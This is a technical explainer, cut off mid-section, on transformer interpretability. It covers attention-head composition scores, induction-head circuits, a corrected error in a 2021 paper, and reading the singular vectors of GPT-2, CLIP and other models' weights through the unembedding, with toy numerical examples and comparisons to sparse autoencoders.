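$$\begin{aligned}x_i^TW_{QK}x_j={}&y_i^TW_{QK}\,y_j+y_i^T(W_{QK}W_{OV})\,a_j\\&+a_i^T(W_{OV}^TW_{QK})\,y_j+a_i^T(W_{OV}^TW_{QK}W_{OV})\,a_j\end{aligned}$$

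In *key composition*, the earlier head changes the later head's keys through the product W_QK W_OV. In *query composition*, it changes the later head's queries through W_OVᵀW_QK. The transpose of that product, W_QKᵀW_OV, has the same norm and has the earlier head's matrix on the right, as in key composition. In the last term, the earlier head affects both sides. Wang proves that, after normalization, this term cannot be larger than either one-sided product, so it does not need a separate score.

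*Value composition* affects what the later head moves, through the product of the two OV matrices. The pair then behaves like a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Two previous-token heads in a row, for example, move information two positions forward.

The product of two matrices can be large merely because both have large weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore divide its norm by the norms of the two matrices, which gives the *composition score*:

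$$C=\frac{\|M\,W_{OV}\|_F}{\|M\|_F\,\|W_{OV}\|_F}$$

| Composition | M, from the later head | What the earlier head can change |
|---|---|---|
| Query | W_QKᵀ | what the later head looks for |
| Key | W_QK | which positions match |
| Value | W_OV | what the later head moves |

The score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an earlier and a later head both have the matrices of the first toy head above. The later head's queries read the second coordinate, which the earlier head writes to, so the query score is 1. Its keys read the third coordinate and its values read the first, so the key and value scores are 0.

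In terms of singular vectors, as both Wang and Yamagiwa and colleagues show, the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

θ_kl is the angle between the k-th read direction of M and the l-th write direction of W_OV. The weight p_k is the square of M's k-th singular value divided by the sum of the squares of all its singular values, and q_l is the same fraction for W_OV. If M reads along the first axis with a singular value of 3 and along the second with a singular value of 1, then p_1 is 0.9 and p_2 is 0.1. An earlier head that writes only along the first axis gets a score of about 0.95, and one that writes only along the second gets about 0.32.

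An online post, *formalizing composition*, requires that a measure of composition not depend on the basis chosen for singular vectors that share a singular value. The Frobenius norm meets this requirement because rotating either basis does not change it.

Key composition is better measured with W_QK than with W_K alone, even though W_K is what reads the keys. A key direction that no query ever matches has no effect on attention. Wang points out that using W_K alone would count such a direction in full, while W_QK gives it a singular value near zero. The length of a row of W_K also depends on the arbitrary basis inside the head, but W_QK does not.

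### What random matrices score

In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.1 is well above chance. The squared cosines between a unit vector and any complete set of d perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, none of the d directions is favored, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. The squared composition score is a weighted average of such squared cosines, with weights that add up to 1. Its mean for randomly oriented matrices is therefore exactly 1/d, whatever their singular values. Unrelated heads score about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in the smallest GPT-2 and about 0.009 in GPT-3, which has 12,288 dimensions.

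The highest realistic score is also well below 1. A score of 1 is possible only if both matrices have rank 1. If two heads each use 64 directions equally, and the later one reads from exactly the 64 directions the earlier one writes to, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125.

Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang goes further and derives an exact formula for the spread of the squared score, so that each pair of heads gets its own measure of how unusual it is. The smallest GPT-2 has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The table gives the share of them that lie at least two standard deviations from chance:

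| Composition | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs lie that far out on either side. Training therefore aligns many pairs of heads and reduces the alignment of many others. It also tends to keep a head's values from drawing on what earlier heads write. Wang leaves the reason open.

Nearly half of all scores are significantly above chance, so a score above the random baseline is weak evidence that two heads work together. Wang instead looks for pairs that stand out from other pairs of the same type at the same distance between layers. This leaves 1,051 links out of 28,512 candidates.

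### How two heads build an induction head

An *induction head* continues repeated text. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will come next. In the text "A B … A", it attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B.

A head in the first layer cannot do this by comparing tokens, because the key at B would describe B, while the query at the second A matches keys that describe A. The head needs the position at B to contain the information that the previous token was A. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer can write that information there, and key composition lets the induction head read it.

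A toy version has four coordinates. The first two record whether the current token is A or B, and the last two record the same for the previous token. A start token has only zeros. The previous-token head copies the first two coordinates of the previous position into the last two of the current one. The induction head's QK matrix compares the first two coordinates at the attending position with the last two at the attended position.

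| Position | Token | Stream after the first head | Score given by position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Only position 3 matches. If larger weights raise its attention score to 5, softmax gives it about 98% of the attention, and an OV matrix that copies the current token then promotes B. The product W_QK W_OV has two ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product and both factors each have norm √2, so the key score is √2/(√2 · √2), or about 0.71, which is the maximum for heads that use two directions equally. The query score is 0.

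Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in the second layer of a small attention-only model. To check that these heads did not rely on familiar phrases, they ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has not occurred earlier, an induction head attends to the start token and does almost nothing.

The composition score measures only the size of a product, so a head that attended away from repeated tokens could score as high as one that attended to them. But a matching head should have mostly positive eigenvalues in the token-by-token version of its key-composition term, and a copying head should have them in its expanded OV matrix. All the induction heads had mostly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. These heads were chosen for their high key-composition scores, but a high score does not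 make eigenvalues positive, so the eigenvalue check was not circular.

The pattern also appears in larger models. Wang computed the scores for the smallest GPT-2 without choosing a behavior in advance. One previous-token head in the fifth layer had the highest key score with each of the five known induction heads. Wang then grouped the model's heads by their strongest links, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of that whole group with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone and a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads. The group therefore included other heads that contribute to copying.

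*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks key scores during training. As the induction heads formed, their scores with first-layer heads outside the circuit fell.

### The error in the 2021 paper

Elhage and colleagues had to correct their diagram of these composition scores. Their software library sped up work with large low-rank matrices by reordering products to keep the intermediate results small. Reordering is valid for eigenvalues, because AB and BA have the same nonzero ones, and for the trace, the sum of the diagonal. But the library also wrongly reordered products before computing Frobenius norms, which depend on singular values. Elhage and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the code may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values.

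Two small matrices show why this fails:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

AB and BA both have only zero eigenvalues and a trace of zero, so the reordering rule holds for those quantities. But AB has a Frobenius norm of 0, while BA has a norm of 1. The norms differ because B reads and writes the first coordinate, while A reads the second and writes the first. When B acts first, as in AB, its output is in a coordinate that A doesn't read, whereas in BA, A acts first and B reads all of its output.

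For key composition, with subscripts for the later head (2) and the earlier head (1), the correct norm is

$$\|W_{Q2}^T\,W_{K2}\,W_{O1}\,W_{V1}\|_F$$

The library instead computed one of these:

$$\|W_{K2}\,W_{O1}\,W_{V1}\,W_{Q2}^T\|_F\qquad\text{or}\qquad\|W_{V1}\,W_{Q2}^T\,W_{K2}\,W_{O1}\|_F$$

Both reordered products contain the factor W_V1 W_Q2ᵀ, which is not in the original product. This factor is large when the earlier head's values and the later head's queries read from the same directions. An induction head and its previous-token head meet this extra condition because the induction head's queries read the same token information that the previous-token head has moved. In the toy example, the correct and mistaken norms are both √2. If the later head's queries read two unrelated coordinates instead, the correct norm would still be √2, but the mistaken norm would be 0.

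The mistaken measure therefore detected induction well but missed most other kinds of composition. The original diagram showed significant key composition with just one first-layer head, and no significant query or value composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition overall, though the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit is therefore more complex than Elhage and colleagues first described, though they had already noted that induction heads in other models can use more than the minimal pair of heads.

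They also measured the contribution of virtual heads without using the norm. They ran the model repeatedly with fixed attention weights and removed every path that passed through two heads' OV matrices. This had little effect on the model's loss, which supports their conclusion that value composition matters little in this model.

There is a valid way to get the Frobenius norm from small matrices. The squared norm of a matrix P is the trace of PᵀP, and inside a trace you can move the first factor to the end. Wang uses this to write the squared norm for key composition as

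$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(X^T\,(W_{Q2}W_{Q2}^T)\,X\,(W_{V1}W_{V1}^T)\bigr),\qquad X=W_{K2}W_{O1}$$

Every matrix in the trace is 64 by 64. The reordering is allowed because the expression is a trace once it has been squared. Computing all three scores for every pair of heads in the smallest GPT-2 takes about 0.1 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

### What the score misses

The composition score weights all input directions to the earlier head equally, because the Frobenius norm averages over inputs that vary equally in every direction. Real stream vectors have larger components along some directions than others. Suppose the product of two heads' matrices has singular values 3 and 1, and real inputs have an average squared component of 0.01 along the first read direction and 4 along the second. The term with singular value 3 then contributes 0.09 to the average squared output, and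 the term with singular value 1 contributes 4. Wang therefore describes the scores as a map of "potential connectivity, not traffic". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a data-weighted measure to compare the directions that different heads read from and write to.

A single score for the whole product can also miss a connection that uses only a few directions. If two heads each use 64 directions equally and share exactly one, that direction adds only 1/4,096 to the squared score, less than a fifth of the chance level. Yet one shared direction may be enough for communication, since *Talking Heads* (2024) finds heads that communicate through one or two dimensions.

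Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the strongest singular directions dominate the composition score. Their alternative, the *projection kernel*, ignores singular values and measures only how much two subspaces overlap. They tested both measures on a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, checking whether the highest-scoring pairs contained heads that earlier research had assigned roles in the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. This is only one task, and ignoring singular values gives a barely used direction the same weight as a dominant one.

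Folding layer normalization's gains and its subtraction of the average into the weights also changes the composition scores, even though the model's output stays the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of the three types, and only 16 of those 60 pairs were still on the lists after this folding. With the projection kernel, 57 of 60 remained. Their main comparison used the original weights, so the composition score might have done better or worse with folded ones.

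Folded weights are better for measuring what a head reads, because the gains act on the stream before it reaches the head. Wang uses them throughout. Older versions of TransformerLens folded the weights by default and the current version does not, so the same script can give different scores in different versions.

Folding doesn't remove the division by each vector's standard deviation. That division doesn't change which earlier head contributes most at any one position, but the factor varies between positions. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that in GPT-2 this variation acts like an if-then condition on token positions, which no score computed from the two heads' weights alone can detect.

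## Do the singular vectors of trained weights mean anything?

A composition score reduces two heads to a single number. To find out what one head writes, an analyst can look at its singular vectors individually, but each is an unlabeled list of several hundred coordinates. Several groups have tried to interpret these vectors using only the model's weights.

### From a singular vector to a list of words

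In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, used the unembedding for this. They took the SVD of a weight matrix, multiplied W_U by one singular vector to get a score for every token, and read the tokens with the highest scores. For an OV matrix, substituting the SVD shows what the scores mean:

$$W_UW_{OV}=\sum_i s_i\,(W_Uu_i)\,v_i^T$$

If the head attends to a vector with a positive component along v_i, this term directly raises the logits of tokens with positive entries in W_U u_i and lowers those of tokens with negative entries.

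Here is a toy unembedding with four tokens and a two-dimensional stream:

| Token | Row of W_U | Score for u = (1, 0) | Score for −u |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| flame | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| the | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| ice | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The list for u starts with "fire" and "flame", and the list for −u starts with "ice". Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, an analyst has to read both lists.

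Only one of an MLP matrix's two sets of singular vectors lies in the residual stream. For W_in, these vectors are the read directions, and for W_out, they are the write directions. Millidge and Black multiplied both by the unembedding W_U to get a score for each token. This makes sense for read directions too, because W_U = W_Eᵀ in GPT-2, so a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the read direction.

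Millidge and Black turned to singular vectors after trying the same translation on individual MLP neurons, as Dar and colleagues had done. Most of the neurons' token lists mixed unrelated topics, and Millidge and Black considered the published examples cherry-picked.

### Themes in GPT-2

The main model was GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In the later layers, the singular vectors of a single head often covered different parts of one broad subject. For one head in layer 22, the subject was writing and media. Its second vector corresponded to words for writing, the third and fourth to recordings, the fifth and sixth to journals and newspapers, and the seventh to social media. Another head in the same layer had vectors with clear but unrelated themes, including frost, rain, and dogs. Some heads had few readable vectors, and in early layers most MLP vectors were unreadable.

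The first singular vector was usually an exception, with very common tokens at one end and very rare ones at the other. Davis Brown applied a similar analysis to the image classifier VGG-16 and also found the top direction less interpretable than the others. It tended to respond to a fur or hair texture shared by many image classes. The direction that a matrix stretches most may therefore carry something common to most inputs, so an analyst who looks only at the top vector could wrongly conclude that the matrix has no interpretable structure.

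The QK matrices gave much weaker results. Millidge and Black suspected that these matrices handle grammar and position more than topic. An induction head, for example, works the same way for any token, so the listed tokens would not form a family of related words.

As a control, they applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. The singular vectors of such a matrix point in random directions, so the control shows that the unembedding does not produce themes from just any direction. It doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same trained matrix. A head whose outputs relate to media might give readable lists for many mixtures of its write directions. A stricter control would rotate the singular vectors among themselves, which keeps the subspace and changes only the axes within it. The choice of axes can also be fragile, because singular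 vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable.

### How reliable are the labels?

Millidge and Black estimated that roughly 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers are interpretable. They supported this with two rounds of labelling. They labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, covering the first 40 read directions of W_in in each of the 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists with two clear themes and most borderline cases.

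Larger models have tens of thousands of directions, so they then used GPT-3 for the job. They used one prompt to ask what most of the words in a list had in common, and another to ask whether the answer was right. They counted a direction only if it passed both.

| | By hand | By GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| MLP matrices | W_in | W_in and W_out |
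| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| From early to late layers | almost steady rise | noisy rise, often from 40–50% to 80–90% |
| From first to last direction | low, then high, then lower | about 70–80% throughout |

Both methods show that later layers are more readable, but they give different results for how readability changes with the order of the singular vectors. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. In the manual reading, the first vector was unreadable and the later ones gradually lost their themes, whereas with GPT-3 all 30 were about equally readable.

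The examples in the prompts explain part of this. One listed "the", "and", "a", "to" and some punctuation marks, and gave "most of these words are prepositions" as the correct answer. This taught GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the human labellers had rejected in the first singular vector. The answer is also a poor description, since "the" and "and" are not prepositions. Another example taught GPT-3 to reject a list containing related words. The list included "feather", "flying", "Wings", "Winged" and "Balloon", and the answer given was that the words had no shared meaning.

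Results also varied with the number of examples and the balance of positive and negative ones. GPT-3 tended to make up themes for uninterpretable lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. Millidge and Black had no correct answers to check against, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. The percentages are therefore rough, and the contrast with random matrices is much better supported than a difference between, say, 60% and 80%.

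Even a correct label may describe only part of a vector. Millidge and Black also built a search tool that converts words into a direction and finds similar singular vectors. When they gave it a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting direction had a cosine of about 0.5 with the original vector, so that direction accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

### Removing the "fire" direction

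Deleting a direction tests whether a label predicts anything about the model. To remove term i, you subtract it from the matrix:

$$M'=M-s_iu_iv_i^T$$

The other terms stay unchanged. In the toy example, deleting a term that writes along (1, 0) would remove the head's direct push towards "fire" and "flame" and away from "ice".

Millidge and Black deleted a singular vector in layer 22 whose list was about fire, and used a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" as the next word. The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other singular vectors of the same head. It rose when they deleted the vector for ice.

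The effect was specific but seldom large enough to change what the model did overall. Other heads and MLP layers also contributed to the answer. The tested direction was chosen because its label was clear, so we can't infer from this test how many of the other labels would pass.

### Describing a vector with several concepts

A list of nearest words describes a singular vector poorly if the vector combines ideas that no single word covers. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "apple" is (0, 1), and a singular vector is (0.8, 0.6). The nearest word is "red", with a cosine of 0.8, but 0.8 times "red" plus 0.6 times "apple" gives the vector exactly.

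Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, used such sums for CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. They decomposed the rank-64 OV matrices in the last four layers of its image encoder (ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each). They then moved the write directions into the shared space and described each with a few concepts from a large list. An algorithm adds the concepts one at a time, scoring each by how well it explains what is still missing from the vector, with a bonus for similarity to the concepts already chosen.

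The bonus is there because accuracy and readability conflict. Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent sets that reconstructed the vectors poorly, and adding more concepts hardly helped. Without the bonus, the algorithm reconstructed the vectors well but chose unrelated concepts. With the bonus, the results fell between these two, as judged by the cosine with the original vector and by ratings from the language model GPT-5-mini. Even 50 concepts did not reproduce every vector perfectly, but replacing all the write directions of the last layer with their reconstructions barely changed the model's image classification accuracy.

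In the published examples, several first singular vectors have clear themes, unlike those in GPT-2. One is described by shades of red and another by winter scenes. A third is described by "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it represents the number two.

Gentile and colleagues also tested their labels by deletion, on a larger scale than the "fire" experiment. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose concepts described backgrounds, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. The table gives the accuracy in percent, overall and for the group of images on which the model does worst:

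| Change to the model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

TextSpan is an older method that labels whole heads by running the model on a large set of images. The singular vectors did slightly better than TextSpan without using any images. The random baseline matters most because it shows that the improvement came from choosing the right vectors.

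Other edits had much smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual material by deleting the matching vectors. For unsafe text queries, the safe image then appeared among the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. The corresponding rate for unsafe image queries rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a classification task added 0.3 to 1 percentage point on three datasets. So the labels were good enough to find backgrounds, but deleting vectors with a given label doesn't reliably remove the concept from the model.

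CLIP is also an easier case than a language model. It is trained to embed images near their descriptions, so we can use its text encoder to match directions near the end of the image encoder with text descriptions. A language model's unembedding can only match directions with single tokens.

### When is the unembedding a good translator?

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well the unembedding predicts a direction's effect on the logits in the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B. They added a write direction u to the residual stream and compared the ranking of the resulting logit changes with the ranking of the entries of W_U u. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers, ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and reached about 0.91 in the last layer. For attention directions, it reached about 0.75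 in the last layer.

The unreadable directions in GPT-2's early layers may therefore have a meaning that a token list can't show, as with the token tables of early heads. The same may be true of Millidge and Black's QK results.

Manvi and Tajreen also question whether one should decompose a whole matrix at once. They cut the MLP's output matrix and the attention layer's output matrix into blocks of columns, took the SVD of each block, and compared the resulting write directions with those of the whole matrix. Their measure is the average share of the layer's squared output that lies along a direction on real text, minus the share for a random direction:

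| Layer | MLP, whole matrix | MLP, blocks | Attention, whole matrix | Attention, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 12 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| 18 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.102 | 0.383 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.146 |

Both methods beat random directions, and the blocks score far higher than the whole matrix almost everywhere, but the comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix SVD. With the default settings, each method supplies 36 directions for the MLP matrix. The shares along 36 perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks don't have to be perpendicular. The blocks' average of 0.172 over 36 directions adds up to about 6.2, which is possible only if many of the directions overlap and the same output is counted repeatedly.

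Multiplying the whole-matrix averages by 36 gives totals that look more favorable. In layer 18, the top 36 of the MLP matrix's 2,304 write directions together carry nearly 60% of its squared output on real text. The SVD therefore finds directions that the model uses heavily, at least as a group. This doesn't show whether each direction has its own meaning, and Manvi and Tajreen don't label theirs.

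### Decomposing the MLP and the unembedding

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, ICML 2026) splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into rank-1 parts called detector–effector units. In each unit, a singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how much of an "effector" vector the unit writes. A second method measures how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that this method finds the most important pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that must first train an auxiliary network.

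MLPs are harder to split in this way than OV matrices because of the nonlinear function between W_in and W_out. Suppose one term of the SVD of W_in adds 3 to the input of an MLP neuron and another term subtracts 3. Together they leave 0, and GeLU returns 0. Separately, GeLU would return about 3 for the first term and almost 0 for the second. The effects of two read directions of W_in therefore don't add up, although the effects of two write directions of W_out do. So measuring what each unit contributes to actual predictions is more useful than listing its tokens.

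The unembedding itself is another matrix that one can decompose. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, did this for open models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Here the write side already has one entry per token, so the singular vectors give token lists without any translation. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens for the first 30 singular vectors of each model, and scored each list by the average cosine between its tokens' rows in W_U:

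| Model | Two largest singular values | Average score | Most coherent lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.8 and 11.4 | 0.14 | punctuation and common words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.7 and 107.2 | 0.39 | English in pre-1800s spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.4 and 22.9 | 0.25 | Korean characters |

Other lists in GPT-OSS-120B contained software terms or words used in specifications, such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED". One in Gemma-2-2B contained adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". For Gemma-2-2B, the lists were the same before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that training changed some lists, but others containing offensive vocabulary remained.

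The lists are easy to read, but the scores are harder to interpret. Tokens at the top of a list all have a large component along the same direction, and this alone raises the cosines between them. Suppose each token's row has a component of 3 along the shared direction and a remainder of length 4 that is perpendicular to the remainders of the others. The rows then have length 5, and the cosine of any two is 9/25 = 0.36, even if the tokens have nothing else in common. A comparison with random matrices that have the same singular values would show how much of each score is due to this effect.

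Miyashita also infers from the old spellings that Gemma's training data contained many old books. That is possible, but a cluster's coherence doesn't measure how much old text was in the data. The same paper explains that tokens which rarely occur in training can end up with nearly identical rows, so a cluster may be tight because its tokens are rare.

The paper also uses the SVD to search for these neglected tokens, some of which make models behave erratically. For each token, it multiplies the absolute value of the coordinate along each singular direction by the corresponding singular value, adds up the results, and flags tokens with unusually low totals. In GPT-OSS-120B, this flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, including one already notorious among users of Chinese and Japanese. The length of a token's row would also be small for such tokens, and computing it requires no SVD.

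### Three features in two dimensions

All these methods are limited by the SVD, which gives only perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the matrix has dimensions. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, the features can't all be perpendicular. Readers of Millidge and Black's analysis raised this objection soon after it appeared.

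A small example has three features in a plane, with angles of 120 degrees between them. As the columns of a matrix, they are

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.866&-0.866\end{bmatrix},\qquad WW^T=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{bmatrix}$$

Both singular values are √1.5, or about 1.225. Because they are equal, the write directions can be any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, and the SVD does not single out the three feature directions. Even if the software happened to return one feature direction, the second vector would be perpendicular to it and so at least 30 degrees away from the other two features.

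Unequal strengths help only partly. If the first column is twice as long, the singular values become about 2.121 and 1.225. The first write direction is now the strong feature, (1, 0). The second is (0, 1), which is not a feature and has a dot product of 0.866 with one of the weaker features, −0.866 with the other, and 0 with the strong one.

In a language model, that second vector could have a convincing token list, with words for one feature at one end and words for the other feature at the other end, as with fire and ice. The analyst would have good labels for a direction that the model doesn't use as a feature. Readable token lists are therefore only weak evidence that singular vectors match the features a model uses.

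Superposition affects the weights between features too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. It multiplies the model's matrices to get the direct weights between tokens, learned features and logits. These connections all pass through the stream's 256 dimensions, so the model can't set each weight independently.

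In one study, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this effect. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only 0.01, but finding them required running the model on hundreds of millions of tokens. For some features the largest weights were sensible, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to Chinese characters. The study did not test the SVD, but the SVD also ranks directions by the size of weights, and the token lists made from those directions rank tokens the same way.

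### Does the low rank of a head help?

One reader who raised the superposition objection also suggested why it might not apply to a single head. A head has only 64 dimensions, so it may specialize in a few features and ignore the rest. Those few could be nearly perpendicular even if the features in the residual stream as a whole are not. Millidge and Black answered similarly that a weight matrix need not pack features as densely as the vectors it acts on do. But they accepted that their method couldn't rule out the possibility that the model uses mixtures of singular directions.

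Their own results give the reply mixed support. If the reply is right, heads should be easier to read than MLP layers, whose matrices have a much higher rank. Heads did tend to have more unified themes. But the singular vectors of MLP layers often stayed readable past the 50th, while those of the OV matrices often became harder to read from about the 30th.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested the idea in a toy model where they could see the true features. The model learned to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, while an attention head learned to attend whenever one feature was present in the current token and another in an earlier one. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features.

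They also prove a formula for this case. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the current token, and those of Y the features that can occur in the earlier one. If the head should respond only to the pair x₁ and y₁, the best QK matrix is a multiple of

$$(XX^T)^{-1}x_1\,\bigl((YY^T)^{-1}y_1\bigr)^T$$

In the 120-degree example, XXᵀ is 1.5 times the identity, so its inverse only changes the length of x₁. A head that detects the feature (1, 0) in both tokens therefore has a rank-one QK matrix whose left and right singular vectors are both (1, 0). The SVD finds the feature this head uses, even though it can't find the three features in the matrix that contains them all.

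If the features are spread unevenly, a singular vector can point in a different direction from the feature it detects. Suppose that there are only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond to the first. The formula gives a singular vector along (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees from the first feature. This is the best detector for that feature because it is perpendicular to the second and so ignores it.

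The directions of real features are spread very unevenly. Franco and colleagues looked at sparse autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2, which have 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions. The squared spread of these directions along the most crowded axis was roughly 11 to 56 times what an even arrangement would give. Their proof that singular vectors stay close to the features applies only when this ratio is at most about 1.2.

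They therefore stretched the toy model's features to match GPT-2 and trained the head again. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75 even near the upper end of the range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best match among ten perpendicular directions in a ten-dimensional space would average about 0.61 even if the directions were chosen at random.

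Franco and colleagues also tested heads with more features to detect than dimensions. In one test, the head had five dimensions and between five and ten pairs of features to detect. The most important pairs each kept their own singular vector, while all the surplus pairs shared the one with the smallest singular value, so the head could no longer tell those pairs apart. Superposition can therefore occur within a head, but in this model it mostly affected the least important features.

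Two properties of the toy model make clean results more likely. The feature pairs had different strengths, which avoids ties between singular values. The feature directions could also change during training, and those that the head used became perpendicular to the others. In a real model, many heads and MLP layers use the same features, so no arrangement of the features can suit every head and layer. Franco and colleagues leave the case of several heads open, though they also found signs of alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia when they ran the models on text.

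The low-rank reply therefore works for a head that depends on a few features of different strengths. It doesn't help with the embedding or unembedding, and it helps little with MLP matrices. We also can't use it to predict which heads are simple enough.

### Comparison with trained dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders avoid the limit on the number of directions. If each input in the 120-degree example contains only one of the three features, the data lie along three separate rays, and a dictionary with three entries can represent each input with a single entry. The SVD doesn't use this information because it is computed from the weights alone.

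A sparse autoencoder must be trained on a large collection of the model's internal vectors, and it usually reconstructs them with some error. The SVD needs no training and takes seconds to minutes, and its terms add up to the original matrix exactly. Gentile and colleagues also point to studies in which autoencoders trained on similar data learned quite different dictionaries, and to features that failed to respond when they should have because a more specific feature responded instead.

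Most of the weights-only studies compare their methods with autoencoders on the resources required. Xue and Andrzejak emphasize speed and fidelity to the weights. Gentile and colleagues list the training and data that autoencoders need, but their numerical comparisons are with TextSpan and random edits. Miyashita's analysis does not involve autoencoders, and Manvi and Tajreen say they don't claim to replace autoencoders for finding concepts. Singular vectors therefore offer a first look at a matrix that takes little compute, but these studies don't show that the vectors identify concepts as well as a trained dictionary does.

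Trained dictionaries don't always find the right units either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares two kinds of sparse network on a model built so that the true parts of each MLP output are known. One is a sparse autoencoder, trained only on the outputs, and the other is a transcoder, trained to imitate the MLP from input to output. Measured by average cosine, the transcoder's directions were 52.6% closer to the true ones than the autoencoder's. An autoencoder can therefore describe a layer's outputs without recovering the parts that produced them.

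Singular vectors should also be compared with the model's own neurons. Millidge and Black had dismissed neurons as too mixed, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the claim in its title for the vectors inside MLP layers, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Neurons need no further training and are not limited to perpendicular directions, and each MLP layer in GPT-2 has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. They are therefore a more demanding baseline than random matrices for the singular vectors of MLP layers.

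## Do singular directions explain what a running model does?

Most of the labels in the previous section came from weights alone. To find out what a singular direction contributes while a model processes text, researchers measure how the model's internal vectors project onto that direction, or delete it and see what changes. With these experiments, they have found single directions that pass a recognizable signal from one attention head to another. They have also found that the SVD's ordering of directions is a poor guide to which ones matter.

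### What random matrices predict

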